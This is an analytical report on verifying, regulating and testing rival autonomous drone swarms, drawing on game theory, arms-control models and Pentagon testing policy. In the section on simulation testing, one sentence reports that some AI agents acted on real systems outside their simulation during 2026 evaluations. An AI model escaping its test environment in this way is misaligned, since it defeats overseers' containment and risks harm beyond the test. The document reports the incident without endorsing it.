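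In *Competition adds complexity*, Goldsmith and Mundhenk added an opposing team to the cooperative problem. They asked whether one team has policies that give each of its members a positive result whatever policies the other team chooses. A policy here is a response rule that may depend on everything an agent has observed so far. This problem belongs to the class NEXP^NP, which includes the cooperative problem's class and is probably larger. Allen reaches the same class in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* under one definition of rational competition.

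These results rule out an efficient general method for designing the best swarm against every possible enemy. But a state may settle for a swarm that is merely safe, and checking given rules is much easier than finding the best ones. Goldsmith and Mundhenk's proofs include simpler cases in which every agent reacts only to its current observation. If all the rules are known, calculating the outcome takes polynomial time, which computer scientists call efficient. If the rules could be any of this simple type, checking all the possibilities is about as hard as the neural-network problem. Much of the difficulty thus comes from not knowing the rival's rule, and secrecy between rivals guarantees that neither side will know it. Even the efficient calculation needs a table of all joint states, which for 200 drones would be impossibly long without abstraction.

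### How far the tools reached in 2025 and 2026

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) summarises a round in which eight teams took part. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks thirteen tools. The largest network in the 2026 round had 138 million parameters, about ten thousand times as many as an ACAS Xu network.

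The questions about large networks are narrow, though. The largest network classifies photographs, and the tools had to determine whether specified changes to a photograph's pixels could change its label. Other networks, with up to 7.4 million parameters, recognise objects indoors, and the tools had to determine whether the label stays the same when the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. A weapon designer would rather know whether a controller stays safe from every state it could be in. One set of problems in the competition covers this question, but its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and they control systems with two to six state variables.

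The tools also time out and make mistakes. While preparing one set of problems, the organisers gave the eventual winner 60,000 questions about image classifiers and 1,000 seconds for each, and it failed to finish 2,994. In the main part of the competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample. The winner did so once, the fourth-placed tool 94 times and an unfinished prototype 955 times. A state that relied on such a tool would need to check its answers separately, and the organisers eventually want to require proofs that others can check.

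Since 2026, a new version of the competition's standard format has let engineers express questions about several networks at once, including two opposing ones, but results for groups of learning agents are still small. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) studied teams of five to seven drones. They translated the neural networks into decision trees, which are much easier to analyse, and checked 18 properties, of which 16 held. The estimated probability of a collision was 0.3 per cent, under a limit of 1 per cent. The proofs apply to the trees, and only experiments support the claim that the original networks behave the same way.

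Farooq and Iqbal's drones are all on the same side. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also considers agents with a common goal, which lets its method check them one at a time. By definition, the whole group is free of violations if every agent meets its own requirements. Separate checks cannot rule out escalation, because two swarms can each meet all their owners' requirements and still fight. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for verifying AI agents, found no general framework for combining proofs about arbitrary groups of agents.

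### What one side can prove alone

If a property depends only on North's own machines, North can prove that it holds whatever the enemy does. In assume-guarantee reasoning, such a proof requires no assumption about the surroundings. Suppose each drone may fire at most two shots. A small device between the drone's software and its gun could count the shots and block the trigger after the second. The proof would concern only this device, so it would work even if the software that selects targets were a huge neural network that nobody could verify. Such limits add up without coordination, so 50 drones could fire at most 100 shots even if they lost contact with each other.

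*Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (2018) mentions a design of this type, in which separate, verified hardware keeps a drone within a *geofence* (a virtual boundary). It also reports that writing exact specifications for monitoring a drone is extremely difficult and expensive, though worth the effort.

The table compares four properties that North might want to prove.

| Property | What the proof takes for granted | How South could defeat it |
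|---|---|---|
| No drone fires more than two shots | The counter and the trigger block work | Tamper with the hardware |
| No drone fires outside a set area | The drone knows its position, and the stored boundary is right | Send false GPS signals |
| No drone fires unless the enemy has fired | The drone recognises an attack correctly | Use decoys or manoeuvres that look like an attack |
| The encounter does not escalate | South's response rule has a low enough gain | Choose to escalate |

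The limit on shots requires the fewest assumptions, because a device can count shots without observing the outside world. The limit on area depends on the stored boundary, and *A New Approach to Complex Dynamic Geofencing for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) notes that a geofence relies on how accurately its shape matches the real area. It also depends on signals that an enemy can falsify. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a study of drone computing, warns that false GPS signals can deceive a drone about its location, and recommends detecting them and using other means of navigation, such as cameras. A proof that assumes sound sensors therefore partly assumes that the enemy will fail to deceive them. This assumption matters most for the ban on firing first, since the sensors have to distinguish an attack from a fault or a glint of sunlight.

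One side can guarantee some properties that involve both sides. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) treats a meeting of two aircraft as a game between independent players. Earlier analyses severely restricted how the other aircraft could manoeuvre, but this paper proves that one's own aircraft has a strategy for avoiding a collision even if the other pilot changes course. Such a proof has to assume some physical limits, because no strategy could avoid an aircraft of unlimited speed. But North can estimate the speed of South's drones more easily than it can obtain their software.

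The collision proof is possible because one aircraft can prevent a collision by getting out of the way. North cannot prevent escalation alone, because South can keep firing after North stops. North can therefore prove only a conditional statement, for example that an exchange dies down if South's gain stays below a certain value, or a statement about its own share of the shooting.

If South also proved a limit of 100 shots, the two sides together could fire at most 200. Neither state would have to run a joint test or understand the other's targeting software to establish this total. But North would have to confirm that South's proof describes the devices installed on South's drones, which is a problem of treaty verification. The limit would also apply only to the machines, so the two governments could still order further attacks after the last of the 200 shots.

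## Models of rival developers: secrecy, adaptation and skipped safety work

Competition between builders does not alone make a combined system dangerous. Many airliners carry TCAS (called ACAS in international rules), a device that warns pilots of a possible mid-air collision and tells them to climb or descend. Rival firms make it, and units from different makers have to react correctly to each other within seconds. In the late 1980s Bendix-King and Honeywell built units to the same published standard, and United and Northwest flew them for more than 4,500 hours on commercial flights. The conditions these firms could take for granted help show what rivalry between states adds.

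### One encounter between two airliners

Suppose two airliners at the same height are eight nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots. A booklet by the American aviation regulator, the FAA, describes what their TCAS units do:

1. Each unit sends radio queries, which the other aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The unit divides the distance by the closing speed and finds that the aircraft are 30 seconds apart.
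2. One unit usually classifies the other aircraft as a threat slightly earlier. It compares climbing with descending and, in this case, chooses to climb.
3. It sends a message that restricts the other unit to descending, and repeats the message every second.
4. When the other unit also detects a threat, it already has this message, so it tells its pilots to descend.
5. If both units detect the threat at the same moment and both choose to climb, the one whose transponder has the higher address number reverses its choice.
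6. Both units keep checking, and they can strengthen or reverse their advice if the other aircraft does not move as predicted.

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, engineers first worked on collision-avoidance systems that needed no messages or other cooperation from the other aircraft, but they could not ensure that two aircraft would choose compatible manoeuvres. Several manufacturers later built systems that worked well in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines rejected them because they would have given too many false alarms in the crowded air around airports.

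The developers of TCAS ran millions of simulated encounters. The FAA's safety studies estimated that TCAS would cut near-collisions by more than 90%, although it would cause a few new ones. The makers also corrected the design together. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew manoeuvred against its TCAS advice, and the next version of the standard included better logic for such cases. Chludzinski (2009) assessed that version with a program that generates encounters, in *Evaluation of TCAS II Version 7.1 Using the FAA Fast-Time Encounter Generator*. According to *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* of the International Civil Aviation Organization, evaluators used the same safety simulation when the organization added a successor, ACAS X, to the common rules.

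### The same encounter between enemies

If the aircraft are armed drones belonging to North and South instead of airliners, each builder wants the other's system to fail. South's drones will not answer North's queries, so North has to find them with radar or cameras. North can still calculate the time to closest approach and choose a manoeuvre from the geometry, as TCAS does when the other aircraft has a transponder but no TCAS.

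Rival drones could not coordinate this way. If North's drone announced that it was about to climb, South's could use the message to aim. South could send messages too, but North would have no reason to believe them. The tie-break makes the aircraft with the higher address give way, so South could gain an advantage by programming its drones to report the lowest address available. The rivals would also lose joint tests and shared corrections, for the reasons given earlier.

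The FAA says that TCAS also depends on the other aircraft not manoeuvring in a way that defeats its advice. The ACAS X proof described earlier relaxes this assumption for collisions, but even a drone that can always avoid a collision can be shot down.

Bendix-King and Honeywell competed for customers, but a Honeywell unit protects its passengers best when the Bendix-King unit in the other aircraft also works. North, by contrast, benefits if South's targeting software fails during a battle. The two states share an interest in avoiding a battle that neither wants, but that interest conflicts with the secrecy each needs to win one.

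### Why checking an agreement exposes the weapon

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, model this conflict with a state that might build forbidden weapons and a rival that wants to check that it does not. An agreement has to meet two requirements. The *transparency requirement* is that the rival has a good enough chance of detecting a violation to make cheating unattractive. The *security requirement* is that monitoring does not reveal so much else that the rival would rather use the information to attack, or to build up its own forces, than keep the agreement.

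The transparency requirement sets a minimum level of openness, and the security requirement sets a maximum. Suppose North will sign only if it has at least a 60 per cent chance of detecting a violation, but South cannot safely be open enough to give it more than 40 per cent. No inspection scheme can meet both requirements. If South could safely allow 70 per cent, any chance of detection between 60 and 70 per cent would meet both. In the model, an agreement is always possible if monitoring exposes nothing useful, however tempting it is to cheat. An appendix by Coe and Vaynman shows that the main results still hold when both sides can arm.

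The argument has been tested on three periods of rivalry, including the interwar years and the Cold War. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would reveal its military weaknesses, while France would not trust Germany without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without an inspector on board. During the Cold War, most agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

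Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber weapons, because warships are large and look unlike anything civilian. By that standard, targeting code is close to the hardest thing to limit. South can change it quickly and in secret, so North needs to inspect more. North would also learn far more from the code than whether South is keeping its promise.

Suppose South promises that its drones never fire first. To check this, North has to know how their code defines an attack. The code might classify any drone within 200 metres that closes at more than 80 metres a second as an attacker. North can then confirm that the rule exists, but it also learns that it can approach at 79 metres a second without drawing fire. Inspectors counting missiles at a base might discover other secrets kept there, but here the rule that North must see to verify South's promise is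 itself the sensitive information.

Coe and Vaynman studied the possession of weapons rather than their behaviour, so this application goes beyond their cases. Their historical evidence is also open to other readings, and earlier scholars put more weight on domestic politics. In a 2026 book, Vaynman finds that rivals who expect deception sometimes accept intensive verification when a change of leader or social unrest makes the other side's intentions uncertain. The trade-off therefore does not rule out an agreement on response rules, but it prevents North and South from solving the problem simply by being more open, as two airlines could.

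### Learning from a rival that is hiding its behaviour

North can still watch South's drones and build its model of them from what it sees. If it observes 1,000 close encounters without a shot, it can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a shot in the next one is below about 0.3 per cent. This holds only if the next encounter follows the same rule as the first 1,000. South could fly its drones under a mild peacetime rule and load another one in a crisis, and North could not learn the crisis rule from even a million peacetime encounters.

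Armed forces already keep some radar and radio settings, known as wartime reserve modes, out of peacetime use so that an enemy cannot study them. There is no public evidence that any autonomous weapon has a similar hidden response rule, but a switch to one would be simple to build and hard to detect.

Deception can also hurt the deceiver. Suppose South's drones show a gain of 0.5 in peacetime. North wants a strong defence and sets its own gain at 1.5, which gives a safe product of 0.75. In a crisis, South switches to its real gain of 1.2. This raises the product to 1.8, and an incident grows to about 19 times its original size in five round trips. North has relied on South's false data and chosen a rule that is dangerous to both. South's engineers may understand this but be unable to warn North without revealing the wartime rule.

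The problem can also arise without a plan to deceive. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Good conduct beforehand proves little, because an aggressive state could feign restraint until it had the advantage. Even a state that is sincere today may act differently once it is much stronger or has new leaders. The paper concerns a future shift in world power, but the same doubts apply to a drone force, whose owner's priorities on patrol may change when it expects to lose the whole swarm.

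Hidden behaviour also makes honest evidence less convincing. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed inspections because, in Coe and Vaynman's account, Saddam Hussein feared that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow him. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq had concealed such programmes before, so the lack of direct evidence did not reassure them. This misjudgement contributed to the 2003 war. A state that has caught its rival faking a peacetime rule may similarly treat every later sign of restraint as fake.

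### Two sides that keep learning

Both states will revise their response rules as they learn about each other, and some of these revisions may be automatic. If the revisions eventually stopped, each side could test against a rival whose rules no longer change. Game theorists who study when this happens usually ask whether learning leads to a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

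Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, simulated two players who learn rock-paper-scissors. Each player has a mix of moves, such as 50 per cent rock, 25 per cent paper and 25 per cent scissors, and gradually shifts it towards whatever is doing better than average. The share xᵢ of each move changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (payoff of move i − average payoff)

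A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. In a tie, one player gains a small amount ε and the other loses it. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to use each move a third of the time.

The learners did not approach this equilibrium. When ε was 0, their mixes cycled in regular patterns. When ε was 0.25, some starting mixes still led to regular patterns, but others led to *chaos*, in which a tiny difference between two starting points grows exponentially. Against the same opponent, a player who started with 50 per cent rock, 1 per cent paper and 49 per cent scissors entered a chaotic path, but one who started with 50, 4 and 46 per cent did not. On the chaotic path, a small difference doubled about every 14 units of the model's time, so forecasts of the players' strategies would soon have been useless.

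Swarm tactics could form a similar circle. A quick-firing swarm might beat a patient one, decoys might beat the quick-firing swarm by drawing its ammunition, and the patient swarm might beat decoys by waiting to identify them. If North tests its drones against South's current tactics, the result may be out of date after the next few updates.

Sato and colleagues argue that rivalry favours this kind of unpredictability. An opponent who notices a regular pattern in a player's learning can forecast it and win more often. They conjecture that sufficiently clever learners will therefore either reach the Nash equilibrium or behave chaotically. A weapon's builder has reason to make it hard for rivals to predict, unlike the builders of TCAS, who wanted each aircraft to be easy for the other to predict.

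The simulation makes the strong assumptions that the payoffs never change, that the adjustments are smooth and gradual, and that the players learn by one particular rule. Other assumptions can make the system more or less stable. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, studied randomly generated games with many possible moves and found that the range of conditions in which learning settles down shrinks to zero as the number of players grows. In an example from *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (2025), a system that was stable when the players learned slowly became unstable or chaotic when they learned faster. But *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* describes a game in which chaos gives way to a regular alternation between two states if the players discount their past enough.

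Chaos is also different from escalation. The chaotic players only change how often they use the same three moves, and on average they do as well as they would at the equilibrium. The result gives a reason to doubt that a state can forecast its rival, but no reason to think a skirmish is less likely to stay small.

### Rules that ignore what the rival wants

Many other learning rules can also fail. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved that no rule in a large class, called *uncoupled* rules, leads to a Nash equilibrium in every game. A player using an uncoupled rule adjusts its strategy based on its own payoffs and everybody's current behaviour, but not the other players' payoffs. A state has to use such a rule if it can see what its rival's drones do but not what their designers are trying to achieve.

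One of their examples, a two-player game, resembles the response rules discussed earlier. Each player picks a point on a disk. Near the centre, each player's best response is to pick a point in the same direction from the centre as the other's but twice as far out, which is a gain of 2. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to pick the exact centre.

North's rule has to work against every opponent it might face, including one that is content to stay where it is. The equilibrium against that opponent puts North at twice the opponent's distance from the centre, so a rule that always finds the equilibrium must move North there. The same holds for South's rule. But if each player wants to be at twice the other's distance, the two rules push both of them away from the centre. North cannot make an exception for this case because it does not know South's payoffs and so cannot tell the two kinds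 of opponent apart.

The theorem covers uncoupled rules that are deterministic and smooth and respond only to the current situation. No such rule reaches equilibrium in every game, but a rule may do so in many. For example, some uncoupled rules always reach equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Two states that both want to avoid an unnecessary battle are not playing that kind of game.

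Rules outside the class can do better. In *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can find an equilibrium if the game has one in which nobody randomises. This would be a poor method for armed swarms, because a randomly chosen move might be an attack.

Uncoupled rules can also reach a *correlated equilibrium*, in which the players' choices are coordinated, as when two drivers obey the same traffic light. Hart and Mas-Colell remark, half in jest, that there must be coordination either in the players' adjustments or in the outcome itself. TCAS coordinates aircraft through the messages and address numbers, which hostile builders would have to do without.

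An equilibrium might not be peaceful, because mutual attack can be an equilibrium in Schelling's game between two frightened sides. The learning results show only that North cannot count on experience to bring the pair to a state that North could test.

### Racing at the expense of safety

Rivalry can also affect how much safety work each side does on its own half. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, examine this with a model of teams that race to build the first powerful AI. It has four main variables:

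- Capability, c, is a team's skill, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ.
- Safety, s, is the care a team takes, from 0 to 1. It is also the probability that the team's AI causes no disaster.
- Progress is c − s, because precautions cost time. The team with the most progress wins, and only its AI gets built.
- Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. Its own safe victory is worth 1, a rival's safe victory 1 − e, and a disaster 0.

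Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and each knows the other's strength. If enmity is 1, the weaker team sees a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster, so it will cut its safety to 0 for a chance to win. The stronger team can then keep only as much safety as its lead, which is 0.3, and the chance of a disaster is 70 per cent. If enmity is 0.5, the weaker team stops cutting at 0.3, because below that level it prefers to let the stronger team win safely. The stronger team can then keep a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of a disaster falls to 40 per cent.

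The model's most surprising result concerns information. Let μ be 2 and enmity 1, with every capability in the range equally likely. The average chance of a disaster then depends on what the two teams know:

| What each team knows | Safety the teams choose | Average chance of a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | Full safety | 0 |
| Only its own | Half its own capability | 33 per cent |
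| Its own and its rival's | The leader keeps a safety level equal to its lead, up to 1 | 42 per cent |

In the model in *Racing to the precipice*, a team that knows nothing about either side's skill cannot tell whether skipping precautions would change the result, and the gamble is not worth it. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting corners. If the teams can also see that the race is close, the leader has to cut corners too. The paper also reports that more teams and more enmity can raise the danger, particularly when taking risks matters more than skill.

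For North and South, this is a second way openness could do harm, besides exposing weaknesses. But the information in the model concerns how far ahead a rival is, not how carefully it works. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) argues that developers feel less pressure to cut corners if they can check each other's safety claims. Both can be true, because North may skip tests if it hears that South will field its swarm in March, yet feel able to complete them if it has proof that South is completing its own.

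The race for a first AI also differs from a race to field drones. A state that fields its swarm second has usually not lost everything, so there is less reason to hurry. However, the loser of the AI race never builds its system, so no harm comes from the precautions it skipped. North and South both deploy, so poor testing by either state could start a fight.

Later writers disagree about how strongly rivals are driven to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that losing control of superintelligent AI would threaten the state that built it, so each state would prefer that neither raced to build it and would race only if it expected the other to. They call this a trust dilemma. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, treats AI development as a contest in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. His evidence includes the war between Russia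 and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. His working paper is preliminary, and the drone figures show how fast both sides increased their drone use but don't show that they skipped safety work.

The disagreement is about the value of being the only state to rush. Suppose full testing by both states is worth 4 to each, rushing by both is worth 2, and testing fully while the rival rushes is worth 0. If rushing while the rival tests fully is worth 3, North should test fully as long as it thinks South is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If it is worth 5, North should rush whatever South does. Better evidence about South's testing could therefore end the race only in the first case. Nobody has measured these values for real weapons programmes, and they probably vary with how close the states think they are to war.

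### What armies want for their own sake

All these models treat safety as a burden that brings no military advantage, which is often wrong. An army does not want drones that crash, ignore orders or shoot its own soldiers. In the LessWrong forum discussion *ai arms race*, a commenter on the model by Armstrong and colleagues made the related point that developers have to make their systems safe in some respects for them to work in the real world. Horowitz expects the same concern to make generals cautious.

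How far this motive reaches depends on who suffers from a failure and whether the owner's tests would reveal it.

| Failure | Who suffers | Would the owner's own tests reveal it? | Does the wish for a reliable weapon cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone crashes or does not fire | The owner | Usually | Yes |
| The drone attacks its own side (*fratricide*) | The owner | Often, in exercises with friendly forces | Yes |
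| A decoy fools the drone | The owner | Only if the testers think of the decoy | Largely |
| The drone mistakes an accident for an attack | Both sides | In part | In part, since false alarms waste ammunition |
| The drone answers correctly, but the exchange escalates | Both sides | Only with a good model of the rival's response | Weakly |

For the first two failures, rivalry may improve safety, because an army that expects to fight soon urgently needs weapons that work. A race could still lead it to accept more crashes in exchange for earlier delivery, but it would be weighing its own losses when it made that choice.

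Escalation is different because a strong response can look like good performance. Suppose North tests two versions of its swarm against a simulated attack that follows a fixed script. The version with a gain of 0.5 loses twelve of its fifty drones, while the version with a gain of 1.2 destroys the attackers sooner and loses five. Both obey every order and hit only hostile drones, so a careful procurement officer would choose the second. The script doesn't include retaliation, so the test can't show how the higher gain would escalate a conflict.

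North does have a reason to care about that harm, since it would suffer in an unwanted war. A government that understood the risk could demand tests against an opponent that responds, or cap the gain even if that meant losing more drones. But it only has to count its own losses. Suppose a war would do 100 units of harm to each state, and the higher gain raises the chance of war by 2 percentage points. The expected harm is then 2 units to North and 4 to the two states together. If North values the extra protection at 3 units, it will choose the higher gain even if it calculates honestly, and South will choose it too for the same reason.

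## What militaries can test before use

North's procurement officer chose the more dangerous swarm because the attackers in the test followed a script that left out retaliation. Testing rules could prevent this mistake by requiring an opponent that responds. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, contains some of the most detailed public rules. It replaced the Pentagon's 2012 directive.

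### What the American directive demands

Testers have to show that a weapon works as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". They must also look for unexpected emergent behaviour and confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon's AI quickly. The weapon has to finish each engagement within the time and area its commander intended, or break off or request an operator's input. A tester could meet all these requirements with a test opponent that jams radios, uses decoys and changes its tactics, but never responds to fire with heavier fire.

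The directive aims to reduce "unintended engagements", which it defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, including unacceptable collateral damage. If South's drones fire and North's fire back harder at targets their commander intended, North's shots are not unintended engagements, even if the exchange grows into a battle that neither government wanted. A drone that mistakes a faulty turn for an attack is more likely to count as a failure, because the directive's definition of failure includes unanticipated situations on the battlefield. None of the testing requirements mentions escalation or an encounter between two autonomous forces.

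Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. One exemption covers weapons that attack objects to defend deployed drones, if an operator supervises them. North's swarm might qualify, since it fires on other drones to protect itself. It would still have to pass the tests, but would not need the senior officials' approval. A strict reading of the directive could rule out the exemption, because it defines a supervised weapon as one whose operator can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable, and nobody can do that in one second. The directive does not cover cyber weapons, although Velez-Green's example of a flash war was a cyber exchange.

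Changes to a weapon can require new tests. A modified weapon also needs a new senior review if the countermeasures expected from an enemy differ substantially from those in the earlier approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the tests, if the military need is urgent. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2023 text made a vague review process workable without adding major new limits on the weapons.

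Britain's 2022 policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, is more general. It requires military AI to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, and calls for regular tests, particularly as a system learns or enters a new context. It also requires human involvement suited to the context in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A rival's new software could count as a new context, but the British policy, like the American directive, sets standards only for the state's own systems.

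### Fewer testers and faster approvals

Directive 3000.09 gives a central role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, an office Congress created in 1983. The office sets standards for realistic trials, approves test plans for major weapons and directs the retesting of weapons that have changed since their first operational tests. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth reorganised it in May 2025, writing in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that redundant and inessential functions were slowing the deployment of weapons. The memo cut the office from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

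Hegseth expected downsizing the Operational Test and Evaluation office to save more than $300 million a year, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. Senator Elizabeth Warren replied in a letter that it would lead to service members' deaths and waste taxpayers' money (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the office had less capacity to oversee the testing of 173 weapon systems. Many of the lost posts had been held by staff who assessed individual weapons. This is evidence of weaker oversight, but it doesn't show that the weapons are worse, since the armed services still run their own tests.

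The directive was also due to change. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) dates the order to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. The order also called for standard AI testing methods within 120 days and for plans that include an AI test range.

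Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 speeds up approval for weapons that shoot down drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials will give interim approval when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026).

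Delay is dangerous, since drones may kill people at an undefended base while officials finish their reviews. But the rule depends on somebody noticing the material change. North knows when it alters its own software, but if South alters its software, North's system and its intended use stay the same. The old approval may therefore stand even though North tested against different software. The directive's requirement to review a weapon against new countermeasures would not always help, because many defences against drones fall under the directive's exemptions.

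Testers may soon have more work. According to new targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026, the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* also quotes a Pentagon official as saying that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

### Where each test gets its enemy

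Suppose North has enough testers and follows the 2023 directive in full. Its tests would normally start with simulation and continue with trials on a range, exercises against a team playing the enemy, and a limited deployment.

To simulate South's drones, North's engineers write a program based on intelligence reports, recordings of the drones and guesses about what they would do in South's place. They can vary each guess so that the results depend less on any one of them. If North's gain is 1.2, simulated incidents fade against opponents with a gain below about 0.83 and grow against those with a higher gain. The engineers then know which opponents are dangerous, but not whether South is one of them.

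However, engineers can vary only the features they thought to include in the simulation. If South's drones treat the loss of their radio link as an attack, and North's simulated drones have no radio link, varying the gain will not reveal the problem. Testers also have to keep the software from acting on real systems outside the simulation, as some AI agents did during evaluations in 2026.

On a test range, North's drones, the wind and the sunlight are real, but the enemy is a stand-in, such as a target drone or one of North's own aircraft imitating South's. The stand-in can copy a South drone's speed and shape more easily than its decisions. North could instead fly a captured South drone, which is the closest it can get to a joint test without South's consent. But South may have updated its software since losing the drone, or not installed its crisis rule on drones that might be captured.

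Test results can also mislead if the range differs from the place where the weapon will be used. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, says a model trained on overhead images of Houston would perform poorly on images of Russia or Germany. A drone that learned to recognise attacks over a dry range may also misjudge them over a hazy sea. The group contrasts such systems with older weapons that follow fixed rules, whose behaviour engineers can trace. However, the Patriot missile system, which is rule-based, also shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

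In an exercise, some of North's own soldiers play South. They can adapt during the fight and try tricks that engineers left out of the simulation. But they were trained in North's doctrine, they know South only through North's intelligence, and they risk nothing by escalating. They also cannot react within a second, so they need a swarm, which North's industry would probably build from familiar parts. If both swarms use the same software to recognise threats, and it misses slow approaches, neither will respond to one in the exercise, although South's real swarm might.

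The Pentagon plans to rely heavily on contests of this kind. Hegseth set up Project Agincourt in 2026 to adopt autonomous weapons faster, and its leaders wrote in October that competitions, exercises and combat performance would determine which systems to expand. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes them saying that new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". A thinking opponent is a much harder test than a script. But judges who count only each side's drone losses in a short match would repeat the procurement officer's mistake.

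Limited fielding is the only test stage in which North's swarm meets South's actual drones. North could fly a few drones near the disputed waters with their weapons locked and record each moment when the software would have fired. This would let North measure its false-alarm rate against South's drones. It would not show how South responds to fire, because North never fires and South may be flying under a milder peacetime rule. South would also learn how North's drones move by watching them.

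The directive requires monitoring to continue after deployment, in case changes in the weapon or its surroundings call for new tests. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of ten officials from different military AI projects. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The survey does not establish how common this gap is, because the Pentagon had more than 300 military AI projects, not all of them weapons, and some of the ten surveyed were at an early stage.

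### How much a clean record proves

Suppose that North's swarm passes every trial. If each trial has the same probability p of a failure, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate:

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above this bound, there would be less than a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in the trials. The table applies the bound to a test range that can run 20 live trials a day.

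| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 15 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 4 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 41 years |

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a fleet with 100 close encounters a day would have a failure about every 100 days, so this limit is not especially strict. Showing that a weapon meets it is still difficult, because a good weapon can easily fail the test. A swarm with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, would complete 30,000 trials without a failure only about 22 per cent of the time. After one failure, North would need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

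Simulation lets engineers run many tests quickly. If 100 computers each take ten seconds per run, they complete 30,000 runs in 50 minutes. But the runs may not be independent. Suppose engineers design 30 scenarios and repeat each one 1,000 times with small changes in the wind. If the scenario almost entirely determines whether the swarm fails, they have in effect run only 30 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10 per cent.

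The bound also holds only for the mixture of opponents in the trials. Suppose the swarm fails less than once in 10,000 encounters against every tactic North has tried, but half the time against one that nobody thought of. If South used that tactic in 1 per cent of encounters, the failure rate would be about 0.5 per cent, some 50 times the rate North believes it has ruled out. If South's engineers discovered that the tactic works, South could use it every time, and the failure rate would rise to 50 per cent.

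### What an update does to the result

The calculation assumes that p stays the same, but a software update on either side can change it. North can at least repeat the tests when it updates its own software. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 connects operational evaluation with the automated process that delivers new software, ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* reports. A person must also review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

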